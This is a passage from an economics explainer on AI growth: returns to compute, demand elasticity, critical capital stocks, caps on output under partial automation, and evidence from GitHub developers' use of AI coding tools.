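Estimates of returns to compute also differ because researchers measure different outputs. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Kaplan considers it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor summary of what the finished model can do. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities with almost no change in loss, and that loss is nevertheless a far better measure of capability than total training compute.

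oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the article, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. The index combines many capability tests, and higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 score higher on the index. Anyone who fitted a curve to loss would miss most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

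Task success can depend on compute in yet another way. Consider a job of 100 steps that succeeds only if every step is right. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in training compute halves the error rate per step. The last column gives the value of c that would produce the same gain over that tenfold increase, with inference per attempt held constant.

| Errors per step | Jobs completed | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Equivalent c |
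|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | – | – |
| 4% | 1.7% | 71-fold | 1.85 |
| 2% | 13% | 7.9-fold | 0.90 |
| 1% | 37% | 2.8-fold | 0.44 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 1.7-fold | 0.22 |

The error rate falls at a steady pace, but c is very high while the model can barely do the job and falls towards zero as the model becomes reliable. An estimate of c from jobs that models have just begun to complete would therefore be too high for jobs they already do well. Across the whole economy, c might stay high for longer, because new jobs become feasible as old ones have little room left for improvement.

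The economic value of a report need not rise in proportion to its quality. Merali paid $15 for an acceptable report and $30 for one with a grade of 5 or more. Under that rule, raising a report's grade from 4.9 to 5 doubles its value, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds nothing. Differences in quality also weaken the assumption that running more copies of a model can replace training, because a client who needs one excellent report gets little from a thousand mediocre ones. Erdil and Besiroglu avoid this problem by defining output at a fixed quality, such as lines of code of a certain standard.

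### From output to revenue

More output usually lowers the price. Erdil and Besiroglu assume stable prices, though they accept that falling prices could reduce the gains. The size of the reduction depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

If ε is constant, the price is proportional to Q^(−1/ε), where Q is output. Revenue is price times output, so it is proportional to Q^(1−1/ε). Since Q is proportional to K^(1+c), revenue is proportional to

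K^((1+c)(1−1/ε)).

Revenue rises more than in proportion to compute only if this exponent is above 1. Multiplying it out gives c > (1+c)/ε, or

ε > (1+c)/c.

| c | Revenue after doubling compute, ε=1.5 | ε=2 | ε=4 | ε needed for increasing returns in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 times | 2 times | 2.83 times | above 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 1.68 times | 2.18 times | above 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 times | 1.46 times | 1.77 times | above 11 |

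The condition is very hard to meet when c is low. At c=0.1, sales would have to rise by more than 11% for every 1% fall in price. If ε is below 1, revenue falls as output grows, however large c is. If ε is above 1, the total that buyers would be willing to pay grows with the same exponent as revenue, so the condition applies to the value of the output as well as to revenue.

Recent spending gives a very rough estimate of ε. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If customers' spending on AI work grew at those rates while its price fell 13-fold, the amount they bought would have grown between 39-fold and 52-fold, which implies an ε of 1.4 to 1.5. Compute spending is only a stand-in for revenue. Some of the growth would also have happened without lower prices, as models gained abilities and more people tried them, which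 would make the true ε lower. Even at c=1, an ε of 1.5 is too small for increasing returns in revenue.

The condition matters less in two cases. First, a small developer in a large market can sell more without moving the price much, so it faces a high ε even if the market as a whole does not. Second, if AI systems build the chips they run on, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's chip economy, growth depends on the number of chips rather than the price they would sell for.

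### Over what range are increasing returns supported?

The case that AI output rises more than in proportion to capital is strongest when AI works alone on many separate tasks at a fixed quality, the algorithms stay the same, and new chips go into one larger training run. Any positive c is then enough, and the steady rise in Merali's AI-only grades is evidence that larger training runs were still improving the work. The grades also suggest a limit to how far this continues for those tasks. At about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute, a model graded 6 would reach the maximum of 7 after roughly another hundredfold increase.

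Once training stops helping, a developer can put all its additional chips into inference. Output then follows the fixed-cost function, and output per unit of capital levels off. Suppose that happens after a hundredfold increase in compute. With c=0.5, output per unit of capital would have risen tenfold by then. With c=0.1, it would have risen by only 58%, and spreading the final training cost over more work could bring the total gain to at most 74%. Doubling today's output per unit of capital would then be impossible at any scale, even though returns would be increasing throughout.

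## When do increasing returns create a minimum capital stock?

Increasing returns create a minimum capital stock when a small stock produces too little to replace the capital that wears out and a larger one produces enough. An economy shrinks if its stock is below the minimum and grows if it is above. The minimum exists only if the economy has very little other income and can't borrow much. Most AI developers have other income or can borrow, so the result probably applies to few of them.

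### A worked example

The standard model uses an S-shaped (convex-concave) production function, in which returns to capital increase while capital is scarce and diminish later. Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura (2015), in *Critical Capital Stock in a Continuous-Time Growth Model*, justify the assumption of increasing returns by citing the infrastructure that development requires and the large investments needed to enter some industries.

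A simple example, with labour fixed, is

f(K) = K²/(1+K²).

The marginal product rises until K is about 0.58. The average product, K/(1+K²), rises until K=1, where it reaches 0.5, and then falls.

Suppose, as in the first section, that people invest 25% of output and 10% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows only while its average product, K/(1+K²), is above 0.4. Setting the average product equal to 0.4 gives K² − 2.5K + 1 = 0, so there are steady states at 0.5 and 2, as well as at zero.

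| Capital | Output | Investment | Wear | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.138 | 0.034 | 0.040 | −0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.265 | 0.066 | 0.060 | +0.006 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.100 | +0.025 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.225 | 0.300 | −0.075 |

The critical capital stock is 0.5. If a war destroys 70% of the capital of an economy at the upper steady state, 0.6 units remain and the economy recovers. If it destroys 80%, only 0.4 units remain and the economy shrinks to nothing.

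The critical stock falls as people save more. It is 0.38 at a saving rate of 30%, 0.27 at 40%, and about 0.10 even if people save everything. If they save less than 20%, capital shrinks from every level, so there is no critical stock.

Increasing returns create a trap only if the first units of capital produce too little to replace themselves. If the marginal product at zero capital were above 0.4, even a tiny stock would grow, and increasing returns would make it grow faster.

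### What if the economy produces something without capital?

Now add a constant, c, to output at every capital stock. People invest a quarter of it each year, even when they have no capital. The steady states are where

c = 0.4K − K²/(1+K²).

As K rises from zero, the right-hand side increases to a peak of about 0.042 at K=0.22 and then falls. If c is above that peak, the two lower steady states disappear and capital grows from zero to the upper one. Capital there is about 2.17 and output is 0.87, so a constant equal to 5% of that output is enough to remove the trap.

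A smaller constant weakens the trap but doesn't remove it. With c=0.02, the critical stock falls to 0.41, and an economy that starts below it ends up with 0.06 units of capital instead of none. So a trap can exist when f(0) is above zero, but only if f(0) is small.

Escape can still be very slow, because investment barely exceeds wear when capital is near 0.22. With c=0.042, just past the point where the trap disappears, capital takes more than 1,000 years to grow from zero to one unit, so the economy would look trapped to anyone living in it. The same growth takes about 140 years with c=0.05 and about 40 with c=0.1.

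### When people choose how much to save

Assuming a fixed saving rate exaggerates the trap, because people just below the critical stock could save more for a while to get past it. In *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function*, Skiba (1978) studied the best saving plan over an infinite future. Economists often call the resulting threshold a Skiba point, though Skiba only suggested that it exists. Dechert and Nishimura proved its existence in 1983 for a model with yearly steps.

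The answer depends on the discount rate, r, which measures impatience. At r=5%, people value well-being next year about 5% less than the same well-being now. *Monotonicity and Continuity of the Critical Capital Stock in the Dechert-Nishimura Model* (Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura, 2011) shows that the critical stock is lower in more patient countries and changes continuously with patience. A slight change in patience therefore can't reverse a country's prospects unless its capital is already very close to the critical stock.

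They also give lower and upper limits for the critical stock. It must be above the smallest stock that an economy could maintain by consuming nothing, which is 0.101 in the worked example. The upper limit comes from comparing two uses of capital. Consuming a stock K immediately is worth about as much as a permanent income of rK, while maintaining it provides an income of K²/(1+K²) − 0.1K. The critical stock can't be higher than the level at which maintaining capital starts to provide more income.

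| Discount rate | Critical stock is between | Upper steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.101 and 0.122 | 2.27 |
| 5% | 0.101 and 0.154 | 2.06 |
| 10% | 0.101 and 0.209 | 1.80 |
| 20% | 0.101 and 0.333 | 1.45 |

At all of these discount rates, people who start with 0.4 units of capital would choose to save enough to grow, while an economy that starts with the same amount and always saves 25% would shrink. Much of the original trap comes from the fixed saving rate. But the sacrifice can be severe, since people with 0.2 units have to invest 52% of their output just to replace what wears out. The model has no subsistence level, so it may overstate how easily poor people could save that much.

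"Trap" is also slightly misleading, because people below the critical stock choose to run down their capital. They prefer consuming it to making the sacrifices needed for growth. At the critical stock, they are usually indifferent between building capital up and running it down, but with a fixed saving rate, an economy at exactly 0.5 stays there.

If people are impatient enough, they run down any amount of capital, so there is no critical stock. In *Critical capital stock in a continuous time growth model*, Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura (2019) find the level of impatience at which this happens for a production function almost equal to K²/(4(1+K²)), assuming no depreciation. The function's average product peaks at 12.57% a year and its marginal product at 16.30%.

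- At discount rates up to 0.1%, any positive stock grows, because the function includes a small extra term that gives the first unit of capital a marginal product of 0.1%.
- Between 0.1% and 12.57%, there is always a critical stock, and it rises with the discount rate.
- Between 12.57% and 16.30%, a critical stock exists only if people sufficiently dislike uneven consumption. Running down capital means consuming a lot now and little later, so these people prefer to keep it.
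- Above 16.30%, people run down any stock.

### Why zero output at zero capital is not enough

The condition f(0)=0 does not create a trap by itself. If returns to capital diminish throughout, the average product of capital never rises with the stock. So if a small stock shrinks, a larger one will too.

With f(K)=√K and the same saving and wear, the upper steady state is 6.25. An economy with 0.0001 units of capital produces 0.01 units of output and invests 0.0025, which is 25 times its existing capital. The Inada conditions guarantee that any small positive stock grows.

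Without the Inada conditions, an economy with diminishing returns may shrink to zero, but if it does, it shrinks from every starting point. For example, if output is aK/(1+K), the marginal product of capital is a when K=0. If a=1, any positive stock moves towards 1.5, but if a=⅓, every stock shrinks to zero.

### Can an economy take off from exactly zero?

In the first section's example, where capital grows continuously at the rate s√K, an economy with no capital can either stay at zero or take off. Ignoring wear, the same is true whenever capital grows at the rate

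K̇ = sK^α,

where K̇ is the rate of change of capital and α is between 0 and 1. To find the take-off path, divide both sides by K^α and integrate, which gives K^(1−α) = s(1−α)t if capital is zero at t=0. Therefore

K = [s(1−α)t]^(1/(1−α)).

With s=0.25 and α=⅓, this is K=(t/6)^1.5, so capital reaches 1 after six years and 8 after 24. The formula satisfies the original equation. At 24 years, for example, capital is growing by 0.5 a year, which equals sK^α = 0.25 × 2.

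Capital can also stay at zero for any length of time before following the same path, so the equation has infinitely many solutions and doesn't determine when growth starts. Hakenes and Irmen (2006), in *Something Out of Nothing?*, describe the take-off as having "no causality, not even randomness". With diminishing returns, they distinguish three cases:

- If capital is essential and its marginal product is infinite at zero, the economy may take off at any time or never.
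- If capital is essential and its marginal product is finite at zero, an economy without capital never grows.
- If people can produce without capital, they invest some of that output and growth starts immediately.

A CES function falls into the first case when σ is 1, the second when σ is below 1 and the third when σ is above 1. In the S-shaped example, the marginal product of capital is zero at K=0, so growth can't start from zero capital there either.

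The take-off path has little economic meaning as a prediction, because machines that don't exist produce no output to invest. Hakenes and Irmen present their result as a way to understand Solow's growth model, not as an account of how economies began.

It is more useful to read the path as the limit of growth from smaller and smaller starting stocks. In the example with α=⅓, an economy that starts with a thousandth of a unit of capital takes 5.94 years to reach one unit, and one that starts with a millionth takes 5.9994 years. If capital instead grew at a constant 25% a year, reaching one unit would take 28 and 55 years. So under the Inada conditions, the size of a very small starting stock hardly affects how long the economy takes to reach a given level of capital.

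That conclusion assumes that tiny amounts of capital are implausibly productive. With α=⅓, a millionth of a unit of capital has an average product 10,000 times that of a full unit, but a millionth of a data centre would produce nothing. The Inada conditions are a convenient way to describe economies that already have plenty of capital, but they are poor evidence about the smallest workable AI system.

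### Borrowing as an escape

The models so far describe closed economies, which can invest only what they produce. Suppose an economy with the original S-shaped function has 0.1 units of capital. Even if it consumes nothing, it can't produce enough to replace the capital that wears out. If it borrows 1.9 units at 5% interest, it has 2 units of capital and produces 0.8. It uses 0.2 to replace worn-out capital and 0.095 to pay interest, which leaves 0.505 for consumption and repaying the loan.

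If lenders will provide only 0.3 units, the economy has 0.4, which is still below the critical stock for an economy that saves 25%, even before it pays interest. A limit on debt can therefore bring back the trap.

Majumdar and Mitra applied the S-shaped model to international trade in 1995. In *A model of optimal growth strategy*, Askenazy and Le Van (1999) let a developing country borrow on capital markets. They find that its economy either shrinks to zero or reaches the high steady state, depending on its initial debt, its debt limit or both. A trap also remains if people are very impatient. By contrast, Lee finds in *Optimal Growth and Borrowing with Non-convex Technology* that a small country that borrows and imports some of its inputs does best by always aiming for the highest steady state, even if it starts with little capital.

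If borrowing is unlimited, the initial capital stock no longer matters, but capital must still be productive enough at some scale to cover both wear and interest. In the worked example, the average product peaks at 0.5 and wear takes 0.1, so a large enough loan can pay for itself at any interest rate below 40%, and no loan can at a rate above that.

Some traps can persist even when markets are open. In "Big Push" models, modernising pays for one industry only if enough other industries modernise too. *Industrialisation and the Big Push in a Global Economy* (Kreickemeier and Wrona, 2020) extends such a model to many countries and shows the conditions under which the whole world can be stuck at low income. Under a common set of assumptions about competition and demand, openness to trade doesn't change these conditions, since trade doesn't ensure that industries invest at the same time.

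### Does the trap apply to AI?

A minimum training run gives AI the increasing returns that the trap requires. Take the fixed-cost function Y = 3K − C, and suppose that a developer has no outside money, reinvests a quarter of its output and replaces its chips every three years. It needs an average product of 1.33 to maintain its capital, so its critical stock is 0.6C, or 1.8 times the capital that it uses for training. A developer with less would shrink, and one with more would keep growing. But if training is a one-off cost, the threshold matters only until the developer has paid for it.

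Few developers have to finance themselves this way. Investors can pay for the first training run before the model has earned anything, and a company can use profits from its other businesses. Whether an individual developer can reach the minimum therefore depends mainly on whether anyone will fund it. Lenders may be cautious because chips lose value quickly and a trained model may be worth little once a competitor releases a better one. A small company or a university is much more likely than a large technology company to lack the necessary funding.

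For a whole country, output from the rest of the economy serves as the constant c. In the worked example, 5% of output was enough to remove the trap, and most of what countries produce today doesn't depend on AI. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, a country that produces $1 trillion a year and invests 25% of it could pay for more than five one-gigawatt data centres in one year.

This comparison assumes that people would put all their investment into AI. In practice they choose between AI and other assets, so AI also has to offer a competitive return. If it can't do so at any scale, investment will stay low because of low productivity rather than too little initial capital. If AI is profitable only when chip makers, power companies and software firms all expand together, each may wait for the others. Big Push models describe that problem better than a critical capital stock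 does.

The world can't borrow from anyone else, but it already has a large income without AI. The closed model would fit better if AI systems had to build and maintain their own machines with no help from the human economy. They would then need enough mines, factories and power stations to replace everything that wore out.

Research costs can also create a threshold, even if physical capital has diminishing returns. Privileggi (2013), in *Takeoff vs. Stagnation in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, studies an economy where new ideas come from combining pairs of old ones, and turning the new ideas into useful knowledge is costly. The cost per new idea falls as knowledge accumulates, from three times its long-run level with two existing ideas to only 12% above that level with ten.

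Below the critical capital stock in this model, people eventually stop paying for research, and output settles at a steady positive level instead of collapsing. The critical stock falls as initial knowledge rises, and Privileggi's simulations suggest it reaches zero when initial knowledge is high enough. If AI research works similarly, published algorithms could reduce the capital a new developer needs, even if chip prices stay the same.

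## How much of production must be automated before growth changes?

There is no single share of tasks that must be automated before growth changes. Growth can speed up for years when machines can do only half of all tasks. But if tasks are complements and nothing else about technology improves, growth continues indefinitely only if people keep automating the remaining tasks or machines can do everything. Until machines can do everything, growth depends on how quickly people automate the remaining tasks and how much capital is available for them.

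### The cap on output

In the task model that Trammell and Korinek take from Aghion and colleagues, machines can do a share b of tasks. With plentiful capital, each automated task gets K/b units of capital, each remaining task gets L/(1−b) workers, and output is

Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1−b)(L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

When tasks are complements, ρ is negative, so (K/b)^ρ shrinks to zero as capital grows without limit. That leaves (1−b)^(1/ρ) · L/(1−b), which simplifies to

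L · (1−b)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Without machines, the workers would produce L, so the second factor is the most by which any amount of capital can multiply that output.

| Share of tasks automated | Cap, σ=0.5 | Cap, σ=0.8 | Cap, σ=0.5, workers can't change tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 32 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 10 billion | 100 |
| 100% | None | None | None |

Below 100%, the cap is very sensitive to σ. At 99% automation, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.8 makes it a million times higher.

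In the last column, displaced workers can't move to the tasks that still need people, an assumption *GATE* lets users choose instead of free movement between jobs. Each of those tasks then keeps only its original workers, which lowers the cap by a factor of 1/(1−b).

These multiples compare output with that of an economy without machines. The remaining gain from today's economy can be much smaller. Charles Jones has shown that when σ=0.5, unlimited output of a group of tasks that accounts for a share x of spending raises total output by a factor of at most 1/(1−x). *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) extends this bound to other values of σ. Capital earns roughly a third of income, so by Jones's formula, unlimited capital in the tasks that machines already do would raise output by at most 50%, and larger gains would require automating more tasks.

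### How long can growth last below 100%?

A cap eventually stops growth, but this can take a long time. Suppose σ is 0.5, there is one worker and one unit of capital, people save 25% of output, and 10% of capital wears out each year. If half or more of all tasks are automated, output starts at 2 whatever the exact share, but its later path varies greatly with that share.

| Share automated | Capital grows by more than 10% a year for | Growth falls below 1% a year after | Output levels off at |
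|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 years | 26 years | 3.6 |
| 90% | 20 years | 51 years | 68 |
| 99% | 49 years | 87 years | 6,080 |
| 100% | Ever | Never | No limit |

After 49 years, the economy with 99% automation has about 2,700 units of capital, and the fully automated one has about 3,900. The two would be hard to tell apart from their first few decades alone. Whether growth eventually ends depends on whether automation reaches 99% or 100%, but people alive when growth begins are affected more by the difference between 50% and 90%.

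### Steady automation, steady growth

The table assumes that automation jumps to a new level and stops there. Aghion and colleagues show that if automation advances gradually instead, almost all tasks can become automated without the growth rate changing.

When tasks are complements (elasticity of substitution σ below 1), automating a share b of them has the same effect as multiplying the number of workers by (1−b)^(−1/(1−σ)), because the same people can concentrate on fewer tasks. It also spreads the existing capital over more tasks, so Aghion and colleagues describe automation as increasing effective labour and diluting capital. If σ is 0.5 and people automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the labour multiplier grows by about 2% a year, and so does output in the long run. At that rate, an economy that starts with 61% of its tasks automated would take about 370 years to reach 99%,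 with growth of about 2% a year at the start and the end.

In Aghion and colleagues' worked example, capital's share of income rises from zero to about a third and stays there, even as the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero. Plentiful capital makes the output of automated tasks cheap, which limits their share of spending, while the few remaining human tasks are expensive.

This is roughly how the model explains the past two centuries, when people automated a great deal of work and growth in the leading economies stayed fairly steady. A high automated share is therefore poor evidence that growth is about to change, and the speed at which the unautomated share shrinks is better evidence.

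### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) work out how fast automation must proceed to change growth. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can do. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them, and the automated share rises as computing improves.

Automation can outrun the supply of machines. As explained earlier, people go on doing some automated tasks if capital is scarce, and output is then A(K+L), so machines and workers are perfect substitutes. In terms of the automated share, this happens when

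b ≥ K/(K+L).

Automating further tasks then adds nothing until there is more capital. The threshold doesn't depend on σ, so it's the same however strongly tasks complement each other.

The threshold is 50% of tasks automated when capital and labour are equal, and 91% when there is ten times as much capital as labour. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per worker, which implies a threshold of 82%. Above the threshold, the marginal product of capital is constant, as in an AK economy, and growth is fast for as long as the economy stays above it.

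Whether it stays there depends on how fast capital grows relative to automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, capital can grow by at most 18% a year in the long run. The table follows from their formulas for an economy that always has some tasks left to automate.

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
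| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 20% | 18% | 0% |

When automation advances by up to 9% a year, its pace limits growth, and speeding it up helps workers as much as owners of capital. Above 9%, the supply of capital limits growth, so faster automation only reduces wage growth. Above 18%, automation permanently outpaces the supply of capital, and wages fall to the return on a unit of capital and stay there.

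Korinek and Suh also simulate economies that reach full automation. If this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the process is complete, and growth settles at 18% a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. This timing is consistent with the formula, since an automated share that rises evenly from 61% to 100% over five years reaches 84% after three, just above the initial threshold of 82%.

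An economy can also cross the threshold temporarily. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail that machines can't do. Wages collapse at first, but by about the ninth year people have accumulated enough capital to make labour scarce again, and wages start to recover. A burst of very fast growth would therefore not prove that the economy had changed permanently.

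The 18% growth rate comes mainly from the assumption that a unit of capital working alone produces half a unit of output a year (A = 0.5). In this calibration, long-run growth under full automation is (A − 0.14)/2, where 0.14 is the rate at which capital wears out plus the rate at which people discount the future. Lowering A to 0.2 cuts growth to 3%, and there is no long-run growth if A is 0.14 or below.

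### When do robots become worth building?

Korinek and Suh take the pace of automation as given. In Trammell and Korinek's robot economy, described in the first section, firms decide whether to turn equipment into robots. Let q be the number of workers that a unit of capital replaces as robots, and z the share of capital that stays as equipment. Output is

Y = A(zK)^α (L + q(1−z)K)^(1−α).

Firms keep z at 1 until moving a little capital into robots no longer reduces output, which happens once

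K/L > α/((1−α)q).

From then on, output is linear in capital and labour:

Y = A · α^α (1−α)^(1−α) · (q^(1−α) K + q^(−α) L).

With A=1, α=⅓, q=0.5 and one worker, the threshold is one unit of capital. Output is K^(1/3) below it and K/3 + 2/3 above it, and both formulas equal 1 at the threshold.

At K=0 the first formula applies, and it gives zero output. The second formula would give 2/3, as if the worker could produce something with no capital, but it doesn't hold there. The task model has the opposite problem, since its formula for plentiful capital wrongly gives zero at K=0. Checking whether Y(0)=0 therefore means looking at the whole function, including the part that holds when capital is scarce.

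More capital also moves the task economy away from the region where machines and workers are perfect substitutes, but moves the robot economy into it. The effects differ because the task economy has jobs no machine can do, and these become the bottleneck as capital grows. In the robot economy, machines can do any job, but they are too expensive when capital is scarce.

Reaching the robot threshold doesn't guarantee lasting growth. If people save 25% of output and 10% of capital wears out each year, each unit of capital has to produce at least 0.4 units of output a year to replace what wears out. With q=0.5, a unit of capital without workers produces only a third of a unit, so capital stops growing at 10 units, compared with about 4 without robots. Growth continues indefinitely only if q is above about 0.66. An economy that starts below the robot threshold still grows towards it, so the threshold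 is not a critical capital stock.

How soon an economy reaches the threshold depends on capital growth and robot prices. In the earlier example of a $1 million robot, the threshold is $500,000 of capital per worker. An economy with $200,000 per worker, growing by 2% a year, would reach it in 46 years. If robot prices also fell by 10% a year, it would take about seven years.

After that, extra capital no longer raises wages, and they fall if α times the growth rate of q exceeds the growth rate of A. With α=⅓, general productivity growing 1% a year and robots improving 5% a year, wages would fall by about 0.7% a year while output grew rapidly.

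### From computing power to automated tasks

None of these models predicts when machines will be able to do a given share of tasks. *GATE* makes the share they can do a function of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The function's three parameters are the share of tasks already automated, the training compute needed to automate everything, and the gap between that amount and the level at which further automation begins. Between the two levels, every tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of tasks.

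Suppose that machines do 10% of tasks now, that full automation needs 10^35 operations, and that the gap between the compute at which further automation begins and the compute for full automation is five factors of ten. The automated share then stays at 10% until compute reaches 10^30. Each tenfold increase after that automates another 18% of tasks, giving 46% at 10^32, 82% at 10^34 and 100% at 10^35. With a gap of eight factors of ten, further automation would begin earlier, at 10^27, but proceed more slowly, with each tenfold increase adding about 11%.

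As automation rises steadily, the cap on what machines and people can supply together rises faster and faster. *GATE* uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of about 0.6. If workers can change jobs, the cap is about 5 times what labour alone would supply at 46% automation, and 78 times at 82%. The last tenfold increase in compute before full automation removes the cap. Most of the economic effect therefore comes near the end, where the evidence for any particular estimate of the compute needed for full automation is weakest.

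*GATE* also calculates how many "digital workers" are available for each task, where a digital worker is an AI system that does as much of the task as a person. It divides the computing power assigned to the task by the amount one digital worker needs. Harder tasks need more computing power per digital worker, and tasks slightly beyond a model's training need more still. An economy might therefore be able to automate a task long before it has enough chips to do much of it, the same shortage of capital that Korinek and Suh describe.

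*GATE* assumes full automation. Users can make investors uncertain about whether automation will level off at, say, 70%, but the true path in the model always reaches 100%. The model is useful for working out what would follow from a given compute requirement, but it can't show that any amount of compute would be enough for full automation. Its logarithmic line between the two levels is a simplification made for convenience.

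### Can automation pay for itself?

Korinek and Suh's economy has a single representative household, so it makes no difference who earns the income. If workers and owners save at different rates, who earns it may matter a great deal, because automation shifts income from workers to owners. Edhan and Hellman (2026) study this problem in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from capital and artificial-labour income alone cover all the investment that automation needs, including replacing worn-out equipment, maintaining AI systems and automating further tasks.

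Their production function is

Y = K^α M^(1−α),

where K is ordinary capital and M combines human and artificial labour. A share b of the weight in M goes to artificial labour, which people can accumulate like capital. Human and artificial labour are substitutes, so this economy has no cap of the kind in the task model.

For example, suppose α is ⅓ and the economy has one unit each of capital, human labour and artificial labour, all equally productive. Output is then 1 whatever the value of b. Capital earns ⅓, artificial labour earns ⅔b and workers earn the rest. If a tenth of the capital and a tenth of the artificial labour wear out each year, and automating more tasks costs 0.05, the economy must invest 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25.

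| Share of non-labour income saved | Breakaway occurs when b is at least |
|---|---|
| 40% | 44% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 20% | Never |

Breakaway can happen well before full automation, or it may never happen. Below the threshold, automation can continue if workers save enough. If owners save 40% and b is 20%, workers would have to save about 12% of their wages.

Breakaway may not last. An economy at the edge of the breakaway region stays in it only if further automation raises non-labour saving by at least as much as it raises investment needs. The cost of automating the last few tasks may rise steeply, which would push the economy back out.

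Edhan and Hellman also find that automation can support breakaway while reducing output. If artificial labour in the example is cut to 0.81 units and the exponent that governs substitution is set to 0.5, raising b from 50% to 60% lowers output by 1.4%, because artificial labour is scarcer than the human labour it displaces. But the income of capital and artificial labour rises by 8.8%, which leaves more to invest.

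That result depends on the model's assumptions that artificial labour must do automated tasks even where people would do them better, and that nobody can reverse the automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, people keep doing automated tasks when machines are scarce, so automation never reduces output. Competitive firms would normally keep using people in that case, though a government or a company with other aims might not.

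Breakaway is also a condition on financing, and meeting it implies little about the growth rate. In the example, output is 1 both before and after breakaway. To grow faster, the economy would have to save more than it needs for maintenance and invest the surplus in more capital or artificial labour.

### Land and other fixed factors

Machines that can do everything a worker does still need land, minerals and energy. A fixed input that accounts for 5% of production eventually stops growth driven by saving, but only after an enormous expansion, as explained in the section on essential labour.

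Korinek and Suh find that a fixed factor leaves the threshold share, K/(K+L), unchanged for any given stock of capital. But it also reduces the return on capital as capital accumulates, so with constant technology people stop adding to the stock at some level. If that level were nine units per worker, the threshold could never rise above 90%. The automated share must therefore eventually exceed the threshold as long as automation continues towards 100%, even very slowly.

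In their simulation with a fixed factor that accounts for 10% of production, people automate the remaining tasks at the same slow pace as in the 2% growth case. Wages peak after about 10 years, and machines and workers become perfect substitutes after 25. Without the fixed factor, wages would rise forever. The economy still reaches the threshold, but the fixed factor prevents the lasting fast growth that usually follows.

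If the fixed factor strongly complemented everything else, the limit would be much tighter, because output would be nearly proportional to the supply of resources, however many machines there were. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon. Human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface, and rare-earth metals are widespread at low concentrations. But if energy use rose in step with output, it would grow 5,000-fold in about 430 years at 2% annual growth and in only about 50 at 18%.

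### More code, but few more releases

Software development offers some evidence on how strongly human tasks hold back automated ones. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, Demirer and colleagues matched people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Using all the available types of tool raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 180%. Projects rose by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

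Gains shrink in much the same way for individual tools. Pull requests, in the table, are proposals to merge finished changes into a project.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

To explain this, Demirer and colleagues model software development as a chain in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort. An elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 fits the autocomplete results best, which means that code and the later human work are strong complements. Jones and Chris Tonetti apply the same logic to the whole economy.

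In the fitted model, even an infinite amount of code would raise releases by only 9.5% if human effort at the later stages stayed the same. Autocomplete more than tripled the amount of code, for which the model predicts about 9.1% more releases, so nearly all the possible benefit from writing code faster has already arrived. Further gains have to come from automating the later stages, which agents have begun to do. Agents that work without supervision raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, because they can open pull requests themselves.

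Several things could make the 0.25 inaccurate. The study is observational, and developers may adopt tools when they are about to be busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular non-AI tool, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. That is far less than the effect of AI agents, but it suggests that some of the smaller gains may not be due to AI. AI also tends to write longer code, which inflates the first row of the table. The model assumes the same σ at every stage and holds later human effort fixed, although developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

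Even a precise estimate of σ couldn't show what full automation would do. People remained part of the process throughout the study by Demirer and colleagues, who report no effect on releases for unsupervised agents because those agents can't publish a release. The estimate of 0.25 describes how AI and human work combine while people do the last stage. It helps to estimate how low the cap is when b is below 100%, but the cap disappears at b=100% for any σ. The estimate also doesn't show how close software is to full automation. If agents learn to review and publish their own work, releases could rise suddenly after years of small gains.

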